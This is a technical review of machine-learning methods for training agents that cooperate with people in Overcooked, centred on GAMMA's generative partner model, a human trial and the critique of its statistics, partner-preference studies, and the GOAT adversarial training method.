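In the two-letter game, some people always play A and others always play B. A behaviour clone without memory blends them into a partner that picks at random. A model with a latent variable z can play A whenever z is positive and B whenever it is negative, so each sampled partner keeps to one letter and the cooperator can learn to copy it. This works only if z stays the same for the whole game. If the program drew a new z every round, the partner would again pick at random and no cooperator could average more than 0.5.

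### Earlier generative models of policies

Two systems from 2021 already used one network and a latent variable to represent many policies. *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*, by Derek and Isola, introduced ADAP, which Sarkar and colleagues later used as a baseline for CoMeDi. ADAP draws a three-dimensional latent variable z once per game and feeds it to the policy network. Reinforcement learning trains the network to earn reward without using recordings, while an extra term in the objective pushes different values of z towards different action probabilities.

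A network that receives z can still ignore it, and Derek and Isola measured how far theirs did. In one experiment, an agent could get food from chickens or from towers, but whichever it used first became its only possible source. The agent had no memory, so it could specialise only by relying on z. If T is the target an agent attacks, the information that z carries about it is

I(T; Z) = H(T) − H(T | Z)

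H(T) is the entropy of the targets across all agents, and H(T | Z) is the average entropy for a fixed z. Both are in bits, so with two targets the maximum is 1. The best version of ADAP reached 0.89. The same network without the diversity term reached only 0.32, although across all agents the two targets were attacked about equally often. Variety across a whole set of games therefore does not prove that z controls it. Derek and Isola also warned of "bad apples", values of z that produce unrewarding behaviour because the diversity term favours it.

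*Co-GAIL* (Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2021) is closer to GAMMA's purpose and learns z from recordings of two people working together. Wang and colleagues trained a model of the person and a policy for a robot at the same time, so that the simulated person could react as the robot changed. They found that the model of the person could always produce the most common behaviour, whatever the value of z. To prevent this, they added two losses. The first requires a second network to recover z from the model's behaviour. The second requires the model to reproduce each recorded human action from its estimated z, which protects rare strategies that the model could otherwise merge with common ones.

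GAMMA first fits a generative model of partners to existing recordings of play, which can come from people or from any population of simulated partners, and only then trains a cooperator.

### The encoder, the decoder and the objective

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) reused GAMMA's VAE in their own system, GOAT, and their paper, *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, lists settings that help in rebuilding the VAE. They drew pairs of agents evenly from the population, so most games were between agents that had not trained together. They kept 70% of the games for training and 30% for evaluation. Both the encoder and the decoder use convolutional layers to process the kitchen grid and a 256-unit recurrent layer as memory.

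In GAMMA, z has 16 dimensions, and the VAE trains on chunks of 100 steps, a quarter of a 400-step game. For each chunk τ, the encoder outputs a distribution q(z | τ), with a mean m and a standard deviation s for each dimension of z. A distribution makes sense because a short stretch of play can fit several strategies. During training, the program computes each dimension of z as m + s · ε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution, which lets the training algorithm adjust m and s as it would any other network output.

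The decoder gives the probability p(aₜ | z, τ₍<t₎) of the next action aₜ, where τ₍<t₎ is the play before step t. It is a behaviour clone with memory and one extra input, z.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise

L = E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, τ₍<t₎)] − β · KL(q(z | τ), N(0, I))

averaged over the recorded chunks, with z drawn from q(z | τ). N(0, I) is a normal distribution in which each of the 16 numbers independently has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

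The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder, given the encoder's z, assigns high probability to the actions the player took. With six possible actions, random guessing gives 100 · log(1/6), or about −179, for a chunk. A decoder that gives every recorded action a probability of 0.8 gets about −22.

The second term penalises the encoder for placing a chunk far from the centre of the latent space or too precisely. For one number in z, the KL divergence is

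½ · (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

This is 0 when m = 0 and s = 1, and the encoder's output then contains no information about the chunk. It is about 0.82 when m = 1 and s = 0.5.

The penalty is necessary because the program will later draw z from N(0, I) without any recording to encode. If β were 0, the encoder could give every chunk its own tiny region, far from the others. The reconstruction would be excellent, but a random z would land where the decoder had never trained. If β were very large, the encoder would output N(0, I) for every chunk. The decoder would then have to ignore z, and GAMMA would have only a single model that imitates the whole population.

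Liang and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign in front of β. Maximising that version would reward the encoder for moving away from N(0, I), the opposite of what the method needs. Chaudhary and colleagues print a minus sign, as does *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which trains the same kind of VAE.

The trade-off between the reconstruction and KL terms depends on the decoder's memory. Suppose the decoder gives recorded actions a probability of 0.5 without z and 0.8 with it. Over 100 steps, z raises the reconstruction term by 100 · log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 47, which at β = 1 outweighs a KL divergence of 32. But a decoder with a good memory can also infer a player's strategy from earlier play. If memory alone brings the probability to 0.7, z adds only 100 · log(0.8/0.7) ≈ 13, which is less than 32, so training will reduce the amount of information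 in z and the decoder can end up making little use of it.

Liang and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 32 in nearly all their models. Chaudhary and colleagues raised β gradually from 0 to 1 during training and saved versions of the VAE with different amounts of KL divergence. A designer can use this method to find a suitable β by picking among the saved versions afterwards.

If the 16 numbers share the target of 32 evenly, each has a KL divergence of 2. If the encoded chunks together also match N(0, I), m² + s² averages 1 and the KL divergence per number reduces to −log s, which equals 2 when s is about 0.14. Under these assumptions, the encoder fixes each number to within about a seventh of its spread across chunks.

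This allowance is large enough that z could, in principle, single out one possibility among e³², or about 80 trillion, while a population has at most a few hundred partners. So z can encode details of a particular chunk, such as where a cook paused, as well as the strategy behind it. The extra room may also leave gaps between the encoded chunks, in regions of the latent space where the decoder has not been trained. Chaudhary and colleagues report that a higher β gave better generated actions in a small matrix game, which is consistent with gaps being a problem.

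### Training the cooperator

Once the VAE is frozen, the basic method uses only the decoder. For each game, the program draws z from N(0, I) and keeps it fixed. At every step, the decoder computes action probabilities from z and the play so far, and the program samples the partner's action from them. The cooperator otherwise trains as in the standard procedure.

Chaudhary and colleagues trained their cooperators with PPO for 100 million steps when the VAE had learned from simulated games and 150 million when it had learned from human games. At 400 steps per game, 100 million steps is 250,000 games. If each game uses a new z, the cooperator plays with 250,000 partners once each, whereas an FCP cooperator plays with the same 96 partners thousands of times.

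The VAE imitates the recorded players, so if its decoder played with a person, it would only reproduce what those players did, including their mistakes. The cooperator is instead trained with reinforcement learning. It tries different actions and keeps those that lead to more soups, so it can find a better response to a partner than any in the recordings.

The cooperator never sees z and has to infer what it needs from the partner's behaviour, although some later systems give the cooperator an estimate of the partner's strategy as an extra input. A one-dimensional example shows how the inference works. Suppose that, each time the partner picks up an onion, it either passes it over the counter or carries it round, and that the chance of a pass is

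P(pass | z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2z))

This is the logistic function of 2z. It is 0.12 at z = −1, 0.50 at z = 0 and 0.88 at z = 1. With z drawn from N(0, 1), the chance that a new partner passes its first onion is 0.50. If it does, z is probably positive, and the chance of a second pass rises to about 0.70. After two passes, the chance of a third is about 0.78. A cooperator with memory does better by moving towards the counter as it sees more passes. If the program drew a new z for each onion, the chance would stay at 0.50 and earlier passes would not help predict later ones.

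A game on Liang and colleagues' website shows a GAMMA cooperator behaving in much this way with a person. At first it put onions on the central counter and carried one to a pot. When the person kept placing onions on the counter, it switched to picking them up and filling the pot. In the other clips, one agent ignored the onions the person offered and another stood idle until the person passed it one. The developers chose these clips, so they illustrate the intended behaviour but provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

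### Moving the model towards people

A VAE trained on a simulated population produces partners in proportions that reflect that population, while people may favour quite different strategies. The designer could train the VAE on human games alone, but those are scarce, and Chaudhary and colleagues caution that a VAE trained on too little data may overfit to a few examples.

Liang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to use a small number of human games without relying on them entirely. Their solution, human-adaptive sampling, starts with a VAE trained on simulated games. The encoder converts n stretches of human play into means m₁ to mₙ, and the program averages them:

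h = (1/n) · (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

GAMMA then draws each training partner from N(h, I) instead of N(0, I). This moves the mean towards human play but keeps the variance at 1. Human data determines only the 16 numbers in h, so a few games may be enough to estimate them.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the human games have an average z of 0.6, where the chance of a pass is 0.77. The table shows how moving the centre changes the cooperator's training partners.

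| Centre of the distribution | Partners that pass less than 12% of the time | Partners in between | Partners that pass more than 88% of the time | Average chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 60% | 34% | 0.68 |

The cooperator now trains twice as much with partners that nearly always pass. It still trains with some that rarely pass, which protects it if the human games were unrepresentative.

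An average z of 0.6 can describe very different groups of people. Everyone might have a z close to 0.6 and mix the two strategies. Or 65% of people might have z = 2 and pass 98% of the time, while the other 35% have z = −2 and pass 2% of the time. That average is also 0.65 · 2 − 0.35 · 2 = 0.6, so the program draws the same partners. In the second case, most of those partners mix strategies in a way that no person does, and only about one in 200 has a z of −2 or below, compared with 35% of people. If the two groups were the same size, the average h would be 0 and the human data would not change which partners the program draws.

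One remedy is to sample around several centres. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* clusters the encoded games and draws each partner from around the centre of one cluster. Another remedy would be to pick a recorded human game at random and sample close to its z, though with very few games each recorded player would have a lot of influence.

Keeping the variance at 1 also matters more in 16 dimensions than in one. A random draw from N(h, I) typically lies about √16 = 4 units from h. If people's games all lay within 2 units of h, only about one sampled partner in 900 would be that close. Most training partners would still be outside the human range, even with h in exactly the right place. This may be a useful safeguard, but human-adaptive sampling therefore shifts the population much more than it narrows it.

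Moving the centre cannot teach the decoder behaviour that was missing from its training data, so Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned the VAE on human games. They tried updating only the decoder and updating both the encoder and the decoder. With decoder-only fine-tuning, each human game keeps the position that the original encoder gave it, and the decoder learns to produce more humanlike actions there. But if people differ in how much they hesitate and simulated partners never hesitate, nothing in the encoder's training would have led it to record hesitation in z. The decoder can learn to hesitate as much as the average person, but z may not indicate which partners should hesitate more.

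Full fine-tuning can correct this, because the encoder can start to represent differences that were absent from the simulated population. But it fits more weights to the same few games, so the encoder may learn to recognise individual recordings, and the decoder to repeat them.

### Do the sampled partners cover human play?

The argument for GAMMA is that its generative model covers a wide range of partner behaviour. On their website, Liang and colleagues claim that the model can interpolate between existing agents, covers more modes of behaviour than behaviour cloning, and can supply an infinite number of "human-like" partners. If people's strategies lie between those of the simulated partners, a cooperator trained with the interpolated partners should work well with people.

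Interpolation could help when a population contains only some of the possible combinations of habits. If the VAE represents each habit by a separate direction in the latent space, a random z can combine one partner's clockwise route with another's habit of passing onions. But training does not guarantee this separation. If every clockwise partner in the population also passes onions, a single number in z can encode both habits, and the model may never produce one without the other.

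A plot of the latent space cannot show whether the partners are human-like. The KL penalty pulls the encoded games towards N(0, I), and the program draws new partners from that same distribution, so the sampled points will spread around the encoded games and fill the spaces between them. This would happen even if the decoder ignored z and every partner played identically. Finding human games among the sampled points is also weak evidence, because the encoder gives a position to any game, even one unlike its training data. A better test is whether the decoder, given that position, assigns high probability to the person's actions.

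The other way to test coverage is to decode many values of z and look at the resulting play. Wang and colleagues did this in a small game in which two players fetch treasure from locked rooms and can divide the work in four ways. They made two sets of recordings in which two of the strategies were half as common as the others, and trained a model on each set. They then drew values of z evenly and counted the resulting strategies. Co-GAIL produced all four, while rival methods missed the rarer strategies or produced fewer of them.

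Training with simulated partners who do the task well does not necessarily prepare a robot for real people, as Co-GAIL's handover task shows. In this task, a person passes an object to a robot. A rival method with a latent variable completed 96% of handovers with its own simulated person, but only 28% when the robot faced recordings of human movements it had not trained on. Co-GAIL completed 81% with its own simulated person and 44% with the recordings. The rival's simulated person succeeded more often because it kept to a small region where handovers were easy, while real people used a wider area. Recordings cannot react to the robot, so they are a harder test than live people, but both methods faced the same ones.

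Blending strategies can also cause problems. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a moment in Counter Circuit when a cook stands directly below the right-hand pot, facing left and holding an onion. Some agents in the population prefer to move left, while others turn to the pot above them. A z halfway between the two groups might make each action equally likely. If the decoder chose afresh at every step, the cook could start to leave, turn back and start again, which neither group does. But the decoder has memory, so after one step left it can continue as agents who went left usually did. The partner would then choose at random on each trip and stick to that choice, though people may not play this way.

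Interpolation may also produce no new partners. Chaudhary and colleagues trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space on four policies for a matrix game, in which one player picks a row and the other a column. As they moved across the latent space, the decoder's choices changed from one policy's cells to another's, and they concluded that the model had encoded only those four policies. They wanted this result because they needed partners who would always cooperate, but it weakens the claim that the space between known partners contains new ones. A decoder that stays very close to its training data produces reliable partners but little new behaviour, and letting it depart further may produce partners who cannot do the task.

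Even a decoder trained on cooperative games can produce poor partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues searched the latent space in Multi-strategy Counter for partners that minimized the cooperator's score, they found one that stood still in a corner. A cooperator learns nothing about sharing the work by practicing with such a partner. The VAE may have learned this behavior from its data, because the population came from maximum entropy training, which normally includes early checkpoints.

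A more basic limit is that some strategies may be missing from the recordings. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* acknowledges that its cooperator can truly generalise only to partners who behave similarly to those in its training data, and GAMMA depends on its training data in the same way. If the population never uses tomatoes, as with CoMeDi's in Multi-strategy Counter, the decoder has no examples from which to learn tomato soup. Human-adaptive sampling would not help, because moving the centre changes only how often the decoder's existing strategies appear. Fine-tuning on human games could teach the decoder to use tomatoes if the players in those games used them.

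*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* also checks whether the generative model adds anything to the population it learned from. For each of three populations, the paper compares a cooperator trained with GAMMA to one trained directly with the population's members. Both played with 12 new simulated partners with their own preferences, in a version of Overcooked with order timers and two recipes. The table gives the average scores, with GAMMA's first.

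| Population | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 617 / 427 | 538 / 366 | 38 / 56 | 395 / 289 |
| Maximum entropy | 682 / 437 | 575 / 440 | 32 / 50 | 369 / 336 |
| Preference-based | 574 / 470 | 513 / 454 | 48 / 79 | 388 / 640 |

GAMMA scored higher in eight of the 12 comparisons, though some of the gaps are small relative to the variation between runs. It lost all three comparisons in Forced Coordination. The paper attributes this to the many generated partners that are ineffective or uncooperative, because a cooperator that depends on its partner for every soup then seldom earns a reward to learn from. GAMMA's largest loss was in the Ring kitchen with the preference-based population, whose members were of the same kind as the test partners. When the available training partners are already much like the ones the cooperator will meet, replacing them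 with a model's approximation can lower its score. No such population exists for human partners, and none of these 12 comparisons used people as test partners.

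## The GAMMA trial with 80 people

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, to play with their cooperators. They chose Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter because these are the most complex kitchens. Each game lasted 60 seconds, and each participant played with nine agents in random order.

Eight of the nine agents form four pairs, one for each source of partners: an FCP population, a CoMeDi population, a maximum entropy population and recordings of human play. In each pair, one agent trained directly with a set of partners, while the other trained with partners drawn from a generative model of the same source. For the recordings, the agent without a generative model was a new version of the 2019 cloned-partner agent. For the ninth agent, GAMMA HA, the researchers first trained a generative model on the maximum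 entropy population, then fine-tuned it on human games and used human-adaptive sampling to draw partners closer to human play.

Comparing within each pair measures what the generative model adds when the source of partners stays the same. The researchers trained each agent with five random seeds and picked one of the five versions for each game, so one lucky training run could not decide the result. About half the participants described themselves as novices at Overcooked, and 18% as novices at video games in general.

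The table gives the average scores with their standard errors. The p-values are for the difference between the two agents in each pair.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | p | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 1.4 | < 0.001 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 65.4 ± 1.2 | < 0.001 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 ± 1.4 | 72.2 ± 1.6 | < 0.001 | 27.1 ± 1.5 | 34.7 ± 1.7 | 0.003 |
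| Maximum entropy | 76.2 ± 1.9 | 81.1 ± 2.0 | 0.639 | 64.0 ± 2.1 | 88.3 ± 2.5 | < 0.001 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 ± 1.4 | 59.7 ± 1.4 | 0.010 | 85.3 ± 2.3 | 77.5 ± 2.0 | 0.075 |
| Maximum entropy and human recordings (GAMMA HA) | – | 91.1 ± 3.0 | – | – | 93.1 ± 3.2 | – |

In Counter Circuit, at 20 points a soup, the averages range from just over one soup a minute to about four and a half.

### The claims and the scores

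Liang and colleagues write in the abstract that GAMMA "consistently improves performance", whether the model learns from simulated populations or from people. The improvement was significant in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were the maximum entropy population in Counter Circuit, where the gain of 4.9 points was not significant, and the human recordings in Multi-strategy Counter, where the score fell by 7.7 points. The researchers acknowledge in the body of the paper that modelling the human recordings helped only half the time. The evidence for GAMMA is therefore much stronger with simulated populations than with human data alone.

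GAMMA HA had the highest average score in both kitchens. The paper reports that it beat the most competitive baselines by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in Multi-strategy Counter, but the leads calculated from the scores are much smaller. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA HA averaged 91.1 and the best baseline, the maximum entropy agent, averaged 76.2, a lead of 20%. In Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA HA averaged 93.1 and the best baseline, the cloned-partner agent, averaged 85.3, a lead of 9% that was not significant (p = 0.426). The 60% matches GAMMA HA's lead over CoMeDi in Counter Circuit, and the 43% is close to its 45% lead over the maximum entropy agent in Multi-strategy Counter. Both the claims and the scores appear in the NeurIPS proceedings version.

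Comparing GAMMA HA with the GAMMA agent that used only the maximum entropy population best shows what the human data added. GAMMA HA scored 10.0 points more in Counter Circuit and 4.8 more in Multi-strategy Counter. The paper gives no significance test for this comparison, but the first difference is 2.8 times its standard error and the second only 1.2 times, so the second could easily be due to chance. GAMMA HA combined fine-tuning with human-adaptive sampling, and the trial cannot show which of them helped.

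Earlier human results, which the appendix labels "outdated", show that fine-tuning can also do harm. For these results, the generative model began with an FCP population. The table compares fine-tuning only the decoder with fine-tuning both the encoder and decoder.

| Fine-tuning | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 82.8 | 103.8 |
| Encoder and decoder | 91.8 | 34.1 |

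Liang and colleagues suspected that the full model had overfitted in Multi-strategy Counter, where they had 11 human games for training, versus 37 in Counter Circuit. A stronger KL penalty later removed most of the problem. They recommend choosing between the two by testing with simulated agents, in which full fine-tuning had also done badly.

### What the significance tests counted

Some of the p-values are extremely small, such as 4 × 10⁻¹¹³ for GAMMA HA's lead over FCP in Counter Circuit. The paper names its correction for multiple comparisons, Holm–Bonferroni, but doesn't specify which test it used, what counted as one observation, or whether every participant played in both kitchens.

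The standard errors give a clue to the number of results, n, because a standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. The FCP agent averaged 26.24 points in Counter Circuit, with a standard error of 0.96. If all 80 people had played with it once there, the standard deviation would have been 0.96 × √80 ≈ 8.6 points. But scores go up in steps of 20, so the smallest possible standard deviation for that average is 9.3, which occurs when 69% of games score 20 and the rest score 40. The calculation must therefore have included more than 80 results. With a more realistic standard deviation of 20 points, n would be about 430.

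Several results from one person are not independent evidence, because someone who is good at the game tends to score well every time. Treating them as if they came from different people makes the standard errors and p-values too small. FCP's gain of more than 30 points in each kitchen would probably survive a stricter analysis. CoMeDi's gain of 7.6 points in Multi-strategy Counter and the gain of 6.2 points from modelling human recordings in Counter Circuit are less certain. Each agent also had only five trained versions, and more games with those five do not reduce the uncertainty about how a sixth would have played.

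The correction, however, seems to have been too strict. Holm–Bonferroni multiplies the smallest of eight p-values by eight, the next by seven and so on, leaving the largest unchanged. The printed values look as if every p-value was multiplied by about eight. For example, the maximum entropy pair in Counter Circuit differs by 1.8 standard errors, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.08. Eight times this is about 0.6, close to the printed 0.639. By the same calculation, GAMMA HA's lead over the cloned-partner agent in Multi-strategy Counter had a p-value of about 0.05 before correction. These two results are therefore less clearly negative than they look, although standard errors that are too small would make the p-values too low.

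The fall in score with human recordings in Multi-strategy Counter just missed significance (p = 0.075). The paper lists this p-value under the hypothesis that GAMMA scores higher, which makes the result look like an improvement. The test must have been two-sided, because a one-sided test for improvement would have given a value close to 1 when the score fell.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a later trial with 73 people and reports its analysis more fully. Each participant played in only one of two kitchens, once with each method. The researchers compared scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, and ratings with a paired Wilcoxon test, which compares each person's ratings of two agents.

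### Human recordings against simulated partners

In Strouse and colleagues' trial with 114 people, the FCP agent clearly beat the cloned-partner agent. But in Liang and colleagues' trial, the cloned-partner agent scored twice as high as FCP in Counter Circuit and two and a half times as high in Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues conclude that human data is highly effective, especially in the more complex kitchen.

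Differences between the two studies may explain part of the reversal. The newer FCP population had 24 partners, three checkpoints from each of eight training runs, while Strouse and colleagues had 96. But in Strouse and colleagues' own test with a human proxy, going from eight runs to 32 raised the score only from 9.1 soups to 10.6, so population size alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The cooperators also trained for different lengths of time, 100 million steps with simulated partners and 150 million with human data.

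The clones may have been better too. Strouse and colleagues had very few recordings, and their clones were weak in Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues collected 38 new games of about 400 steps each for Multi-strategy Counter. Knowing what people tend to cook may also help more in that kitchen, because the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. This would fit the cloned-partner agent's high score there.

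The trial does not show that human data is generally better than simulated data. In Counter Circuit, the maximum entropy agent, trained without any human recordings, outscored the agent trained with a clone of real players by 76.2 to 53.5. In Multi-strategy Counter, the cloned-partner agent scored higher (85.3 against 64.0), but adding GAMMA's generative model to the simulated population raised the maximum entropy agent's score to 88.3, enough to match the cloned-partner agent.

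A generative model trained only on the human recordings worked less well, perhaps because there were so few of them. Liang and colleagues also give this explanation. The models of simulated partners had 100,000 games to learn from.

### What the source population leaves out

CoMeDi's population never used tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter, and neither did the generative model trained on its games. GAMMA raised CoMeDi's score there from 27.1 to 34.7, still barely half the score of the maximum entropy agent without GAMMA. Liang and colleagues describe the problem as "garbage in, garbage out". The same method worked well in Counter Circuit, which has no tomatoes, raising CoMeDi's score from 56.9 to 72.2.

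In Multi-strategy Counter, the choice of population affected scores more than adding the generative model did. The three agents that used GAMMA with simulated partners scored 34.7, 65.4 and 88.3, a range of almost 54 points, while the largest gain from adding GAMMA was 31 points. Anyone choosing a population for GAMMA therefore needs a way to check which strategies it contains. Low scores when the partners play with each other are not a sufficient check, since CoMeDi selects for them.

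The FCP results show that a population can be useful for training even when the agent trained directly with it cooperates poorly. FCP's agent scored lowest in Counter Circuit, yet GAMMA more than doubled that score without new recordings. The population must have contained useful behaviour, but direct training with its 24 members did not make good use of it. The paper attributes the gain to the model interpolating between partners and so covering more strategies. The scores fit this explanation but do not test it, because the decoder differs from the original partners in other ways. For example, it copies them only approximately, and its errors could have made the training partners more varied.

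### A proxy gives a different ranking

Tests with the human proxy correctly predicted that GAMMA would help agents trained with simulated populations. They were misleading for agents trained on human data, because the proxy favours agents trained with a cloned partner. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA HA finished with no lead over the cloned-partner agent when each played with the proxy, but it led by almost 38 points when they played with people.

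When Liang and colleagues tested both agents with self-play partners that neither had met in training, a version of GAMMA HA with decoder-only fine-tuning did better. In this case, results with artificial partners that were less like people better predicted which agent people would do well with. But results with self-play partners do not always predict results with people. In the *ZSC-Eval* trial, the ranking of methods with self-play partners in Counter Circuit was almost uncorrelated with the human ranking.

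### Ratings and comments

After every game, participants rated how well the agent coordinated with them, from "very poor" to "very good". They also said whether it had adapted to them, acted like a person or frustrated them. Liang and colleagues plotted the answers but did not run significance tests, so only the broad pattern is clear.

The overall ratings mostly followed the scores. In both kitchens, people rated the GAMMA agents based on FCP and on human recordings above the corresponding agents without GAMMA, and rated GAMMA HA highly. But CoMeDi received high ratings in Counter Circuit, although it scored 19 points less than the maximum entropy agent. In Multi-strategy Counter, people gave more positive ratings to the GAMMA agent based on human recordings than to the cloned-partner agent, even though they scored less with it.

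In their comments, several participants praised GAMMA agents for moving out of the way or picking up onions left on the counter. One complained that the cloned-partner agent "did everything by himself" and missed the onions waiting there. Participants described the plain FCP agent as illogical or inconsistent. Liang and colleagues suggest that such agents become erratic when a person does something the agents didn't encounter in training.

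These comments are weak evidence about how the agents work. The researchers chose which to print and gave no counts. One participant put onions on the counter, saw the FCP-based GAMMA agent do the same, and concluded that it had learned from the example. But in one of the project's video clips, a GAMMA agent put onions on the counter at the start of a game, before it had seen what the person would do. A participant could easily mistake this kind of behavior for learning.

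### People improved as they played

Participants' scores rose during the session. The agents came in random order, so each was equally likely to benefit from the improvement. Practice could still hide an agent's faults, because people can learn to work around them or do more of the cooking themselves.

Suppose an agent often blocks the way. This costs a beginner 30 points a game, but only 10 points once the person has learned to walk round it. If people learn this after four of the nine games, the average cost is

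(4 × 30 + 5 × 10)/9 ≈ 19 points

The trial would then understate how badly the agent does with a beginner. Practice can also widen the gap between agents, for example if people learn to pass onions and only some agents can pick them up.

People also carry what they learn with one agent over to the next. Someone who discovers passing during the third game can try it in the fourth, so late games test an agent with a partner who has never played with it but has experience of the task. Comparing only first games would better reflect play with complete newcomers, but with 80 participants and nine agents, there would be only about nine such games per agent, and fewer in each kitchen. Liang and colleagues show the overall improvement but do not break down the agents' scores by position in the session.

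They say they collected ratings because of this ability to compensate. Two agents may produce the same joint score even if one shares the work well and the other leaves the person to do nearly everything. *Who is Helping Whom* (2025), another Overcooked study with human participants, makes a similar distinction. Its questionnaire asks whether the partner contributed to the deliveries and, separately, whether the partner responded to the person's attempts to work together.

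### What people prefer in a partner

A rating may also reflect preferences that have little to do with the score. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 287 people in a game where a person and an AI agent intercept moving targets worth different numbers of points. The agents followed hand-written planning rules. The "Ignorant" agent went for the best targets it could find, even if the person was already chasing them. The "Omit" agent used the same planner but left out any target the person was about to reach. The "Bottom-Feeder" agent also avoided the person's targets and prioritized the least valuable of the rest. The "Divide" agent stayed in the half of the arena away from the person.

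Each participant played with two of the five agents and chose a favourite, first with one density of targets and then with another. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose each of these four agents.

| Agent | Up to 5 targets at once | Up to 15 targets at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |

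The Ignorant agent was the least popular at both densities, although its teams had the highest average score when targets were scarce, just ahead of Omit's. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams scored slightly higher than Ignorant's, but the difference was not significant. Considering the person therefore made the agent far more popular and lowered the team's score little or not at all.

Mayer and colleagues then found that the gap between a person's score and the agent's reliably predicted people's choices, but neither score did so on its own. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and disliked being far behind more than being far ahead. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets the person was chasing. A model using scores and other recorded behaviour predicted 62% of choices at both densities, compared with 84% and 81% for a model using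 questionnaire answers. The effects of unequal scores and stolen targets are difficult to separate with only five agents, because the Ignorant agent both outscored people and took their targets.

This may help explain why people can rate an agent highly when its joint score is modest. Liang and colleagues' scores don't measure how much of the work each player did, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

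*Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) reports two experiments in Overcooked with an agent whose behaviour depends on adjustable weights. During training, the program picks random weights for putting onions in pots, dishing up soup and delivering it, and rewards the agent accordingly, on top of the normal reward for each delivery, so the same network learns many ways of playing. The idea resembles HSP's hidden rewards, except that the agent itself has the weights and people can set them.

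The first experiment hid the controls. In four of the five original kitchens, all except Forced Coordination, 59 people delivered more soups with this agent than with a self-play agent, and most also preferred it. Preferences matched scores here, as they mostly did in the GAMMA trial.

In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the adjustable agent. They could set the first version's behaviour, could see but not change the second's settings, and had no information about the third's. They rated each partner on a 21-step scale. After allowing for differences in score, McDonald and Gonzalez found that people rated the controllable partner 1.55 steps more effective and 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings. These increases were slightly larger than those from an extra soup, which raised the ratings by 1.25 and 1.23 steps. Seeing the settings without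 being able to change them made a partner seem more predictable, but did not significantly raise its ratings for effectiveness or enjoyment.

People did not always choose the settings with the highest average score for their final game. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some indication that people will give up points for a more predictable partner. But participants had played only a few rounds in each kitchen and may not have known which settings scored best. They may also have thought that a clear division of labour would earn more soups.

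## GOAT: searching the generative model for partners the agent handles badly

GAMMA draws its training partners at random, so a cooperator spends many games with partners it already handles well. To spend more of that time on partners it still handles badly, Chaudhary and colleagues developed Generative Online Adversarial Training (GOAT), which searches GAMMA's generative model for such partners while the cooperator trains. They presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

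### Why hard partners stop cooking

In adversarial training, a second program, the adversary, looks for situations in which the first does badly, so that the first can learn to handle them. In a competitive game, the adversary can simply be a strong opponent. In a cooperative game, the adversary is the partner, and the objective becomes

max over π of [min over μ of J(π, μ)]

Training now rewards the partner μ for lowering the score it shares with the cooperator π, and the easiest way to do this is to stop cooking. Lauffer and colleagues show the problem with a small payoff matrix in which the adversary picks a column that ruins the game whichever row the other player picks. The other player learns nothing about cooperation because none of its choices helps.

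Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, dealt with a similar problem in designing practice tasks for a single agent. A program rewarded for the agent's failures can set impossible tasks, so they rewarded it for regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the agent's score. An impossible task has zero regret, so the program earns no reward for setting it.

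Maximising regret alone does not solve the problem, because a partner can react to what the other player does, cooperating with its own copy and sabotaging everyone else, as in the handshakes that CoMeDi tried to prevent. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a five-round game with three actions. Two of the actions allow the players to cooperate, and the third loses a point and ends the game. Teammates trained only to maximise regret were almost certain to choose the game-ending action in more than a third of the 341 situations in which they could act.

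### Choosing z instead of actions

GOAT's adversary can't control what the partner does at each step. It can only choose the latent variable z, and GAMMA's decoder then plays the partner. Training works as follows:

1. Train GAMMA's VAE on games between members of a maximum entropy population, then freeze it.
2. Draw a random vector from N(0, I) and feed it to the adversary, a small network that turns it into a new vector z.
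3. Let the decoder play one game with its own copy and one with the cooperator, using this z.
4. Calculate the regret, R(z) = J(μ_z, μ_z) − J(π, μ_z), where μ_z is the decoder's policy for this z.
5. Update the adversary to raise the regret and the cooperator to lower it, then return to step 2.

The partner's self-play score does not depend on the cooperator, so lowering the regret with a given partner is the same as raising the cooperator's score with that partner. The cooperator can therefore learn by PPO as before.

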